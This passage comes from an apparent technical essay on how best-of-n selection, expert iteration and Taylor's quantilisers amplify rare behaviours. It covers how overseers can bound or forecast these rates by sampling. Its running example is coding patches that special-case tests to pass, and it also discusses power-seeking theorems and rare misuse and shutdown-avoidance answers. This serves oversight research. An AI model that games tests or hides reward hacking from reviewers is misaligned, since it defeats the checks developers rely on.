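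Not every AlphaGo move was surprising. Baker and Fan (2017) note in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that it usually followed established opening sequences. Humans also play moves to which the policy network assigns a very low probability. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 had the same estimated probability of 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win.

Human players soon began to copy AlphaGo. Baker and Fan describe an early corner invasion that textbooks had discouraged, which at least one professional tried in an official game after AlphaGo used it. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were copying such moves although nobody fully understood how some of them led to victory. The players' results had not clearly improved, perhaps because they did not know how best to follow the moves up. A once-rare move was becoming part of normal play, but human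 players did not have AlphaGo's search to help them choose the next one.

### Training on the winners

Developers can produce the same change in a language model by training it on selected outputs, a method called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. *Expert iteration* repeats this process, with each new model supplying the candidates for the next round. *Best-of-n distillation* aims to produce a model whose single samples have the same distribution as the old model's best-of-n winners. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a form of expert iteration. Its network learned to predict the moves its own search selected, and the improved network then made the search stronger.

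Suppose the model imitates the winners perfectly and the scorer never changes. After one round, the probability that a single sample scores below quantile u of the original distribution is u^n. If the system draws n samples from this new model, the probability that all score below that quantile is (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). After k rounds, the probability for a single sample is u^(n^k), so a sample from the final model has the same score distribution as a best-of-n^k winner from the original model.

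Four rounds with n = 8 are therefore equivalent to best-of-4,096. The developer generates only 32 candidates per training prompt over the four rounds, and users receive the equivalent of a best-of-4,096 output from a single draw. Half of the final model's outputs would fall in the top 0.017% of the original ranking.

In the running example, each round would have the following effect on single samples.

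| Rounds with n = 8 | Equivalent single selection | Correct patch | Ordinary failure | Special-casing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | best-of-8 | 93.5% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | best-of-64 | 93.8% | almost never | 6.2% |
| 3 | best-of-512 | 59.9% | almost never | 40.1% |
| 4 | best-of-4,096 | 1.7% | almost never | 98.3% |

A developer who tracked only the share of correct patches would see a large improvement in the first round, almost no change in the second, and a sudden collapse in the third. Special-casing grows almost eightfold in each of the first two rounds, so measuring it directly would give an earlier warning.

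Threshold filtering need not compound this way. If the threshold stays fixed and the model imitates the filtered outputs perfectly, all of its outputs pass after the first round, and further rounds change nothing. The effect compounds if the developer raises the threshold each round. For example, keeping the top eighth of each new model's outputs reaches the top 1/4,096 of the original ranking after four rounds.

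Training on winners makes oversight easier in one way: outputs that once came only from the top of the ranking become typical, so overseers can find them by sampling the new model once per prompt. A reviewer who reads 100 patches from the model after three rounds should see about 40 that special-case the tests. If the developer had applied best-of-512 to the original model, users would receive such patches equally often, but 100 unselected samples from that model would probably contain none.

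Overseers benefit only if they sample the new model instead of relying on what they learned about the old one. If the developer then adds selection at deployment, the gap between typical and chosen outputs returns. After two rounds, 6.2% of single samples special-case the tests, but with another best-of-8 step, 40% of the chosen outputs do.

### How closely real training follows the ideal

Imitating best-of-n winners is harder in practice than the formula suggests. In their BoNBoN experiments, Gui and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to make these winners more probable. With unlimited data this would reproduce the best-of-n distribution, but they observed only a marginal improvement over the original model. One round of training with n = 8 can therefore fall well short of best-of-8, and four rounds may fall far short of best-of-4,096.

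Part of the problem is that ordinary fine-tuning on winners discards the losing outputs. Gui and colleagues also used the lowest-scoring sample from each batch and trained the model to separate it from the winner by the right amount, which for n = 8 is an average difference of about 18 nats between their log density ratios. Combining this objective with fine-tuning on the winners brought the model much closer to best-of-n. On a dialogue task, the resulting model beat the original far more often than models trained by other methods did for a similar change in response length. These results cover a single round, and small imitation errors could grow or fade when the next round starts from an imperfect copy.

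Imperfect training can also amplify a behaviour more than selection did. If the model imitated the selected outputs perfectly, one round with n = 8 would make no class of behaviour more than eight times as common on any prompt. Real training doesn't guarantee this limit, because a model generalises from its examples. If 0.8% of the winners on 10,000 prompts special-cased the tests, the training data would contain about 80 such patches. The model might learn little from them, or it might start special-casing tests on prompts where it almost never did so before. Wahi argues more generally that changing a model's weights can make an extremely unlikely behaviour readily available and reusable across inputs.

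The n^k formula also assumes that the scorer stays fixed. Wahi distinguishes repeated adaptation to an unchanged scorer from *co-adaptation*, in which developers also revise the scorer as they discover mistakes. If they notice special-casing after the second round and correct the scorer, the third round can reduce special-casing. But the revised scorer may have different mistakes at the top of its ranking, which later rounds will amplify.

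Repeated selection can have lasting effects without changing the weights. Developers can generate variations of a system's instructions, keep the version that scores best and use it for every later input. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

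## What typical samples guarantee about selected ones

When a system selects only once from n candidates, no class of behaviour can be more than n times as common among chosen outputs as among typical samples. A similar limit applies to expected harm, provided that no output has negative harm. The chosen output is one of the n candidates, so its harm can't exceed their combined harm. Each candidate is drawn in the same way as a typical sample, so the expected harm of the chosen output is at most n times that of a typical sample.

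For example, if a coding agent destroys $500 worth of a customer's work in one run out of 100,000, the expected loss is half a cent per run, and at most 8 cents with best-of-16.

This guarantee is the strongest reason to think that selected outputs stay predictable, because it requires so few assumptions. It holds for every scorer, even one that an attacker designed to pick the most harmful candidate. It covers all harmful behaviours together, including those nobody has named. In expectation, 10,000 uses of best-of-100 can do no more harm than a million uses of the same model without selection.

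Selection also can't return anything the base model didn't produce, as Wahi points out. This doesn't rule out much, because a language model usually gives almost any text some tiny probability. The risk depends on how rare a harmful output is compared with the number of draws.

### Taylor's quantiliser

This reasoning comes from more general work by Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who studied in 2015 how a powerful AI system could safely pursue an imperfectly specified goal. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well for reasons nobody intended. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common.

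Taylor's quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action in the base distribution.

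Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and C(a) its cost, which is never negative. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely, and all others become impossible. An action that straddles the boundary gets the leftover probability, which is at most 1/q times its base probability. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and therefore

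Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·C(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. Choosing from the top 10% therefore gives an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% gives one at most 100 times as high. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are costly.

### Why the quantiliser is optimal

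Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a better trade-off between score and guaranteed cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends her proofs.

Suppose the designers know only that an action's harm is never negative and that the average harm under the base distribution is at most k. An adversary who sees the selection rule before assigning harms would put all the harm on the action whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor. If that action has base probability D and the rule makes it t times as likely, giving it a harm of k/D produces an average harm of k under the base distribution and tk under the rule. The worst-case average harm of any rule is therefore k times its largest density ratio relative to the base distribution.

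A rule gets the highest average score without letting any density ratio exceed t by making the highest-scoring action t times as likely, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This rule is a quantiliser with q = 1/t.

There is no guarantee for a rule that sometimes takes an action outside the base distribution, because the adversary can make that action arbitrarily harmful without changing the average harm under the base distribution. Always taking the same action is also dangerous when there are very many actions, since that action may have a tiny base probability. Carey notes that this problem remains even if the system picks its one action by a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour.

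If true utility equals the proxy score minus the cost, a quantiliser's average true utility is at least its average score minus k/q. Lowering q raises both the average score and the possible cost. The table gives an example in which scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is 0.05.

| q | Average score | Largest possible average cost | Guaranteed average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
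| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

A q of about 0.1 gives the best guarantee here. A quantiliser with a smaller q might well do better in practice, since the costs may not fall on the actions it favours, but the designers couldn't rely on that.

Best-of-n with n = 1/q has the same largest density ratio as the quantiliser, and so the same limit on cost. It reaches that ratio only at the top of the ranking, and 37% of best-of-100 winners come from below the top 1%. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the quantiliser therefore gets a slightly higher average score for the same guarantee, 2.67 compared with 2.51 for best-of-100.

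However, a quantiliser gives no more protection than best-of-n against a mistake at the top of the ranking. In the running example, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 returns a special-casing patch 10% of the time, compared with 9.5% for best-of-100.

### Hidden benefits and Carey's experiments

The guarantee holds only if overseers count harms without subtracting benefits. Suppose 99% of typical outputs are worth 1 unit more than their scores, and the other 1% are worth 99 units less. The average error is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. If the scorer ranks the bad 1% first, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 returns only those outputs, each worth 99 units less than its score.

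Carey's version of the theorem allows for this. If outputs can be better than their scores by at most c, and the base distribution's average shortfall is at most k, then the quantiliser's average shortfall is at most (k + (1−q)·c)/q. In the example, k is 0 and c is 1, so the limit is exactly 99. If hidden benefits and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only the base distribution has any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base distribution or always taking the highest-scoring action, rather than from a quantiliser in between.

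Carey also tested quantilisers on three control tasks and games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was scored on its average forward lean. An agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned over and fell. The quantilisers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, had better true performance than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks.

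On the hopping task, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but on the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The trained quantilisers only approximated the ideal ones, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that a worst-case guarantee is a poor predictor of ordinary performance.

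### How many typical samples the guarantee needs

To apply the np limit, an overseer needs an estimate of the base rate p. Suppose the overseer reads k typical samples and none shows the behaviour. The probability of this is (1−p)^k, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/k. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the base rate is below 3/k, and that the rate among selected outputs is below 3n/k.

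If 3,000 samples are clean, the base rate is below 0.1%, but the rate under best-of-100 could still be as high as 10%. The running example comes close to that limit, with a base rate of exactly 0.1% for special-casing. A reviewer who read 3,000 typical patches would have a 5% chance of seeing none that special-case the tests, yet best-of-100 would choose such a patch in 9.5% of uses.

The table shows how many typical samples, all free of the behaviour, an overseer needs for each of three limits on the selected rate.

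| n | Below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 16 | 480 | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

At five minutes per patch, reading 30,000 patches would take 2,500 hours. An automated reader would be faster but may miss some cases. If it detects only half of them, the overseer needs twice as many samples. Finding even one case in k samples raises the upper limit on the base rate from about 3/k to 4.7/k.

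Checking selected outputs directly requires much less reading than checking typical samples. If 300 selected outputs are all clean, the selected rate is below 1%, whatever n is. With n = 100, producing those outputs takes 30,000 draws, but the overseer reads only 300. However, a result from typical samples applies to every scorer, so a developer can replace the reward model without repeating the test.

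The samples must come from the same mix of prompts the system will face in use. The np limit then applies to the average base rate across that mix. If the rate varies between prompts, selection may have less effect than the limit allows. For example, if a behaviour always occurs on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, its average rate is 0.1%, and selection can't raise it.

### Harms too large to rule out by sampling

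Multiplying a small risk by n can matter a lot when the harm is large. Suppose an action would cause $1 billion of damage, and the overseer wants the expected loss to stay below $1 per use. With n = 100, the action's base rate must be below one in 100 billion, and showing this would take 300 billion samples without the action.

Defenders of the guarantee can reply that it still limits how much risk selection adds. If other evidence shows that the unselected model is a hundred times safer than it needs to be, best-of-100 is safe enough too. For example, a developer might know that the agent lacks the permissions to take the action at all. Past use can also provide far more samples than a test. If a million similar tasks without selection produced no incidents, and someone would have noticed one, the incident rate for best-of-100 would be below 0.03%.

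That reply works for moderate harms, such as a broken build or a lost afternoon's work. For a catastrophe, a rate of 0.03% per use is far too high, and almost all of the assurance would have to come from evidence other than samples.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to look for

The np limit applies to every behaviour class, but an overseer can estimate the base rate only for behaviour they recognise. For example, searching 30,000 patches for deleted tests does not show how often patches use special-casing.

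An overseer doesn't need a complete list of bad behaviours, though, because "anything I would object to" is itself a behaviour class. If k typical samples contain nothing objectionable, the 3n/k limit covers all objectionable behaviours together. Suppose a model has 100 harmful tricks, each with a base rate of one in 100,000. A reader who checked 3,000 samples for a single trick would probably miss it, but one who would object to any of the tricks has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

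This doesn't help with behaviour that the reader sees but doesn't recognise as harmful. If special-casing is hidden in a lookup table that looks like ordinary code, someone could read a million patches and still estimate its rate as zero. More samples can't correct this error, and multiplying the estimate by n still gives zero, which makes the result look safe.

### An unsafe base distribution

Capping harm at a multiple of the base distribution's harm is reassuring only if the base distribution's harm is low. In Taylor's setting, the base distribution might describe what humans would do, which gives some reason to expect ordinary actions. MIRI acknowledges that the approach depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

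*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines a much less reassuring case, in which every available option is equally likely in the base distribution. The paper proves that many decision rules favour larger sets of options under most ways of reassigning utilities to outcomes. It connects this tendency with seeking power because an agent that keeps power also keeps more options open. Quantilisers with a uniform base distribution have the same tendency, as does drawing k options uniformly at random and taking the best, so mild selection doesn't make a system safe if the base distribution offers no protection.

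A language model's base distribution is far from uniform. Training on human text makes many of its outputs resemble what people would write, but later reinforcement learning can change this. If that training rewards passing tests by any means, special-casing the tests may be common even before selection. How often people special-case tests is then no longer a good guide to how often the model's samples do.

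The np limit still holds, because its proof doesn't assume that the base distribution is safe. Overseers can't reuse measurements from before reinforcement learning, but they can sample the trained model and measure the new rate. A behaviour that training has made common will be easy to find. The new measurements will be wrong, however, if the model behaves differently on prompts that resemble tests, because the test samples then come from a different distribution than the one users see.

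Repeated selection causes a separate problem. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Language models also behave poorly when selection happens at every step, because the largest density ratio can then grow from n to n^T over T steps.

### A comparison with limited-output optimisers

One argument from AI safety forums is that a quantiliser differs little from a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. Many researchers already thought that restricting an AI system's outputs was not enough to make it safe, so if the two systems are equivalent, quantilisers should be no more reassuring.

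Suppose an optimiser can use a fixed pseudo-random procedure to list strategies drawn from the base distribution. A strategy in the top fraction q will usually appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries, so the optimiser can specify its position with slightly more than log₂(1/q) bits. It can therefore score about as well as the quantiliser.

Conversely, suppose the base distribution gives each b-bit strategy a probability of about 2^(−b), as if its bits were chosen by coin flips. The best b-bit strategy then makes up about 2^(−b) of the distribution, so a quantiliser with q of roughly 2^(−b) scores at least as well as an optimiser limited to b bits.

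But this equivalence covers only the scores the two systems achieve, and the quantiliser's guarantee is about cost. An optimiser that can choose what its output means has no comparable guarantee. For example, a single bit is enough to start a harmful plan if a 1 means "carry out the plan". Best-of-64 makes a choice that takes six bits to record, but it can only pick one of 64 drafts the model has already written, and harmful drafts are no more common among them than in the base distribution.

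The argument is more persuasive when q is extremely small. A hundred bits may be enough to describe a dangerous strategy, and with q = 2^(−100) the expected cost can rise by a factor of about 10^30 under the guarantee. At the values of n developers normally use, the contents of the base distribution matter more than the number of bits.

### Invisible tails

Guarantees based on sampling also weaken as n grows. Gui and colleagues' "invisible tails" lemma concerns two scorers that perform equally well except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. The average utility of their best-of-n winners can differ by at most 1−(1−δ)^n of the full range of utility, a bound that rises with n.

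If δ is one in 10,000, the difference is at most 1% of the range at n = 100, 63% at n = 10,000 and 99% at n = 50,000. The difference reaches these limits when the two scorers' average utility differs by the full range throughout the top region.

Researchers therefore cannot use a finite pool of candidates to establish what happens at larger n. Suppose they have measured average utility perfectly for every n up to the pool size K. For any tolerance, however small, a second scorer could produce a curve that stays within that tolerance of the measured one up to K, then falls back to the average utility of unselected outputs as n grows.

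Suppose one scorer has normally distributed errors, and another is identical except that one output in a million gets a heavy-tailed error instead. Given the same batch of 1,000 candidates, the two can choose different winners only if the batch contains an affected output, which happens at most 0.1% of the time. An experiment of ordinary size would be unlikely to detect the difference. But if utility is bounded, the first scorer's winners approach the best possible quality as n grows, while the second scorer's winners return to the base average.

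The 3n/k limit has the same weakness. It reaches 100% when n is a third of k, so with 3,000 clean samples it gives no useful limit for best-of-1,000. The more exact formula, 1−(1−3/k)^n, gives a limit of 63% at that point and 95% when n equals k.

Extrapolation can succeed despite the corollary. Gao and colleagues chose a formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000. But such a prediction assumes that no different kind of error appears higher in the ranking, which the measurements can't establish. Gui and colleagues therefore advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

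### Which questions the guarantee answers

The guarantee gives an overseer a usable upper limit on how often chosen outputs will fall in a named behaviour class, as long as n is much smaller than the number of typical samples. The true rate may be far lower. For example, outputs in a class with a limit of 10% might never be chosen because the scorer ranks them last.

The guarantee is much less useful for predicting the next chosen action. An overseer can treat "outputs that my forecast gets wrong" as a behaviour class and apply the same formula. A forecast that is wrong for 5% of typical samples could be wrong for up to 56% of best-of-16 winners. The guarantee keeps the error rate among winners below 5% only if the forecast is wrong for at most about 0.3% of typical samples, and few forecasts of what a patch will contain are that accurate.

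The same difficulty arises when a reviewer inspects the chosen action. If the reviewer would wrongly approve 1% of typical patches, up to 63% of best-of-100 winners could be patches the reviewer would wrongly approve. The rate is likely to be high if the scorer learned from similar reviewers' approvals, because it may then give its highest scores to patches they would wrongly approve.

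## Estimating the tail from samples that overseers can afford

The most direct way to learn how selected outputs behave is to run the selection during testing and read the outputs it picks. This uses the real scorer and the real n, so nobody has to guess what the top-ranked outputs look like. However, the result covers only that scorer and that n, so a developer who is still choosing n would have to repeat the test for each candidate value.

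### One pool for every n up to its size

The pool method that researchers use in experiments makes most of that repetition unnecessary. Suppose an overseer draws K samples for a prompt and ranks them by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to K (highest). Every subset of n samples is a genuine best-of-n batch, so averaging over all the subsets gives an unbiased estimate of what best-of-n returns. The overseer doesn't have to list them. The sample ranked k wins a subset when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank lower. This happens in a fraction

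C(k−1, n−1) / C(K, n)

of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each sample's true utility by its fraction and adding up the results gives the expected utility of best-of-n.

For example, a pool might contain five patches, of which only those ranked 3 and 4 are correct.

| n | Rank 1 wins | Rank 2 wins | Rank 3 wins | Rank 4 wins | Rank 5 wins | Correct winner |
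|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Five scored patches are enough to produce the whole rise and fall. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) includes a check on such calculations. If no scores tie, the winner's average rank divided by K + 1 is exactly n/(n+1) for any pool size K. For n = 2 in the example, the average rank is 4, and 4/6 = 2/3.

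The same fractions estimate how often the winner belongs to a behaviour class, and they show which samples are worth reading. With K = 1,000 and n = 100, the 40 highest-ranked patches win 98.6% of the subsets. An overseer who reads only those 40 can underestimate the figure they would get from reading all 1,000 by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The estimate is noisy at large n because it depends mostly on a few top samples. In a pool of 512 with n = 256, the top sample is the winner in half of the subsets, and one of the top four is the winner in 94%. The noise is worse when the behaviour is rare. In the running example, best-of-100 returns a special-casing patch 9.5% of the time. A pool of 1,000 patches for one prompt has a 37% chance of containing no such patch, which gives an estimate of zero. It has a 37% chance of containing one, which gives 10%, and an 18% chance of containing two,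 which gives 19%. The average over many pools is correct, but an overseer with one pool could be badly misled. Using pools for many prompts reduces the noise, although when n equals K each prompt contributes only one winner, as in the direct test.

### When checking true utility is expensive

The pool calculation requires the true utility of every sample that has a fair chance of winning. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one checked output per prompt, such as a logged answer that a customer has rated. The method ranks the logged answer's score against the scores of a pool of unchecked samples for the same prompt. It uses that rank to calculate the density ratio, which is how many times more likely best-of-n is to produce the answer than a single draw is. Weighting each checked result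 by this ratio and averaging over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-n's average utility.

That estimate is noisy because few logged answers come from near the top of the ranking. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore add a model that predicts the utility of the pool's likely winners, and use the checked answers to correct the model's errors. In one of their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was 0.052 wide at n = 8 and 0.455 at n = 256. Without the correction, the interval at n = 256 was only 0.004 wide, but the predictions were off by 0.369 on average and their intervals never contained the true value.

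They also use these estimates to choose n. For each n, they calculate a lower confidence limit on how much selection improves on a single sample, and pick the n with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, they don't select. They tested the rule on the GSM8K maths problems with a small Qwen model and the OASST reward model, a case in which too much selection lowers accuracy. It made fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimated accuracy, and both rules did much better than always using n = 256. The rule protects average utility when there are many checked answers, but not against a rare behaviour that barely affects the average.

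If a developer skips the checking and reports the winners' own scores, a noisy scorer will make those scores too high even by its own standard, because of the optimiser's curse. A language model may be noisy in this way, giving the same answer different grades when asked twice. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that keeping some scores out of the selection fixes this. With five stored scores per candidate, for example, an unbiased estimate is possible for a system that selects on four scores but not for one that selects on five. Scoring the winner once more also works. Both methods remove only the part of the curse that comes from random noise, so a grader that consistently overrates special-casing will overrate it again.

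### Extrapolating to more attempts

A pool of K samples cannot establish what happens when n is larger than K, so any forecast beyond K depends on an assumption about the tail. Much of the work on such forecasts concerns *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an overseer counts misbehaviour as success, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k candidates shows the misbehaviour. This is an upper bound on the probability that the selected candidate shows it. A user who resamples a chatbot until it gives a forbidden answer reaches this bound, because the user is the scorer and selects the forbidden answer whenever it appears.

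Researchers often forecast pass@k by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes to results for small k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise this method because the points come from the same samples and so are not independent, and because the slope at small k may not continue. Suppose the probability that all k attempts fail is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. At ten attempts the first term is more than ten times the second, so the fitted line follows the first. At 1,000 attempts the second term is more than five times the first, and the line predicts far too low a failure rate.

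Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success probabilities vary across prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter distribution between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes on each prompt and calculate pass@k from the fit. They also concentrate their sampling on the hardest prompts, which matter most at large k. Using 10,000 samples for a whole benchmark, they predicted the results of drawing 10,000 samples per prompt more accurately than earlier methods did.

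The choice of distribution matters because it may not be testable from the data. Suppose a behaviour appears in 0.1% of outputs. It might have a 0.1% chance of appearing on every prompt, so that 63% of batches of 1,000 outputs from a single prompt contain it. Or it might appear every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, so that only 0.1% of batches contain it. A test that takes one output per prompt gives the same results in both cases, however many prompts it covers. Resampling the prompts on which the behaviour appeared would distinguish the two cases almost immediately.

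Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that a fixed number of attempts per prompt determines pass@k up to that number, but usually not beyond it, even with unlimited prompts. They used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to work out what 16 attempts per problem could establish about the failure rate after 1,000. For four combinations of model and benchmark, the failure rates compatible with the 16-attempt results differed by factors ranging from 1.5 to over 2,600. With 64 attempts per problem, the remaining uncertainty was about 3% for the two combinations that used competition maths, and almost nothing for the one that used GSM8K. The advice to take more samples per prompt, rather than only adding prompts, also applies to rare misbehaviour, but the factors don't transfer directly because they describe the share of problems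 still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which can be very small.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. A typical safety test has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a deployed model may receive billions of requests a day, so a behaviour that never appeared in the test can still appear in use.

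The method starts from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour. A prompt can have a measurable elicitation probability even if its first output was harmless. When the behaviour is one specific output, the researchers compute p directly from the model's token probabilities. For a broader behaviour, they sample many outputs and estimate p as the fraction that show it.

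They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ becomes a straight line when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of N prompts, they find the score that the line gives for a share of 1/N and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

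Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows of the table below (the numbers are invented). The share of prompts falls tenfold each time the score rises by 0.5, and extending this trend gives the other two rows.

| Share of prompts with at least this score | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
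| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

No test prompt would be likely to produce the behaviour in a single output, but the forecast is that one prompt in a set of 100,000 would produce it about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 kinds of misuse request, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest.

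| Forecast of the riskiest prompt | Fit to the ten highest scores | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The fit to the highest scores came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%. But if the 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. An overseer also can't treat the forecast as a safe upper limit, because about a third of the forecasts were too low.

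The method did better on some other measures. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling at least 100 outputs per prompt, and the average error for the riskiest prompt was 0.17 powers of ten. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 system prompts. The method's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal fit.

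All of these tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same distribution. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so one unusual prompt can change its slope. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would require generating billions of prompts.

### From more prompts to more samples

Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't apply directly to best-of-n, because they are for a system that receives more prompts and gives one output for each. Best-of-n draws more outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. The fitted line doesn't depend on the scorer, so the forecast would be the same whether the scorer ranks the behaviour first or last.

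The elicitation probabilities do carry over, because they are the base rates that the limit 1−(1−p)^n requires. In the invented example, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 6.6%, so best-of-16 could show the behaviour on that prompt up to 66% of the time. For the riskiest prompt in 1,000, the limit is about 1%. Applying the formula to the whole forecast distribution would give an upper limit for a deployed system that selects among samples, subject to errors in the forecast.

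An overseer could also apply the straight-line fit within one prompt, using the highest proxy scores in a pool to forecast how high the winner would score with more candidates. But this would not predict what the winner does.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study a case closer to best-of-n, in which the prompt stays fixed and only the output varies. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B produced one output per request, always choosing the most probable next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled outputs per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful output. Some of that increase may come from mistakes by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, it would flag at least one for 63% of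 the requests even if the model never complied. The increase also doesn't predict what best-of-n would return, since a scorer trained to penalise harmful answers would rank them low.

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate small probabilities without drawing 10,000 samples. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then mix it with the original to keep the two similar. They sample from this altered model and weight each harmful output by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. Suppose the altered model special-cases the tests in half its patches, and each of those patches is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated base rate is then ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and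 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

An overseer could extend this calculation to outputs selected by best-of-n. They would score each example from the altered model with the real scorer, then find its quantile u among the scores of a pool of ordinary samples. Multiplying the example's weight by the density ratio n·u^(n−1) turns the estimated base rate into an estimated rate among winners. With a base rate of one in 10,000 and n = 100, special-casing patches at the 99.9th percentile would make up 0.9% of winners. At the 95th percentile they would make up only 0.006%, which is below their base rate of 0.01%. The pool has to be large enough to place the examples accurately, because the density ratio falls from 91 at the 99.9th percentile to 37 at the 99th.

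This approach has the same limits as the original method. It needs access to the model's weights, which outside overseers often lack, and a judge that recognises the behaviour. If the altered model misbehaves differently from the original model, a practical number of samples could completely miss the original model's form of misbehaviour. The result for one prompt also may not hold for another. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful output often changed by several orders of magnitude.

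### Probabilities too small to sample

For harms that must almost never happen, an overseer may need to estimate a probability of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, were the first to state this as a general problem for language models. They used very small models with one, two or four layers and always took the most probable next token, so the randomness came from the input. They drew random sequences of tokens from one of eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often the model would output a particular token.

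"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

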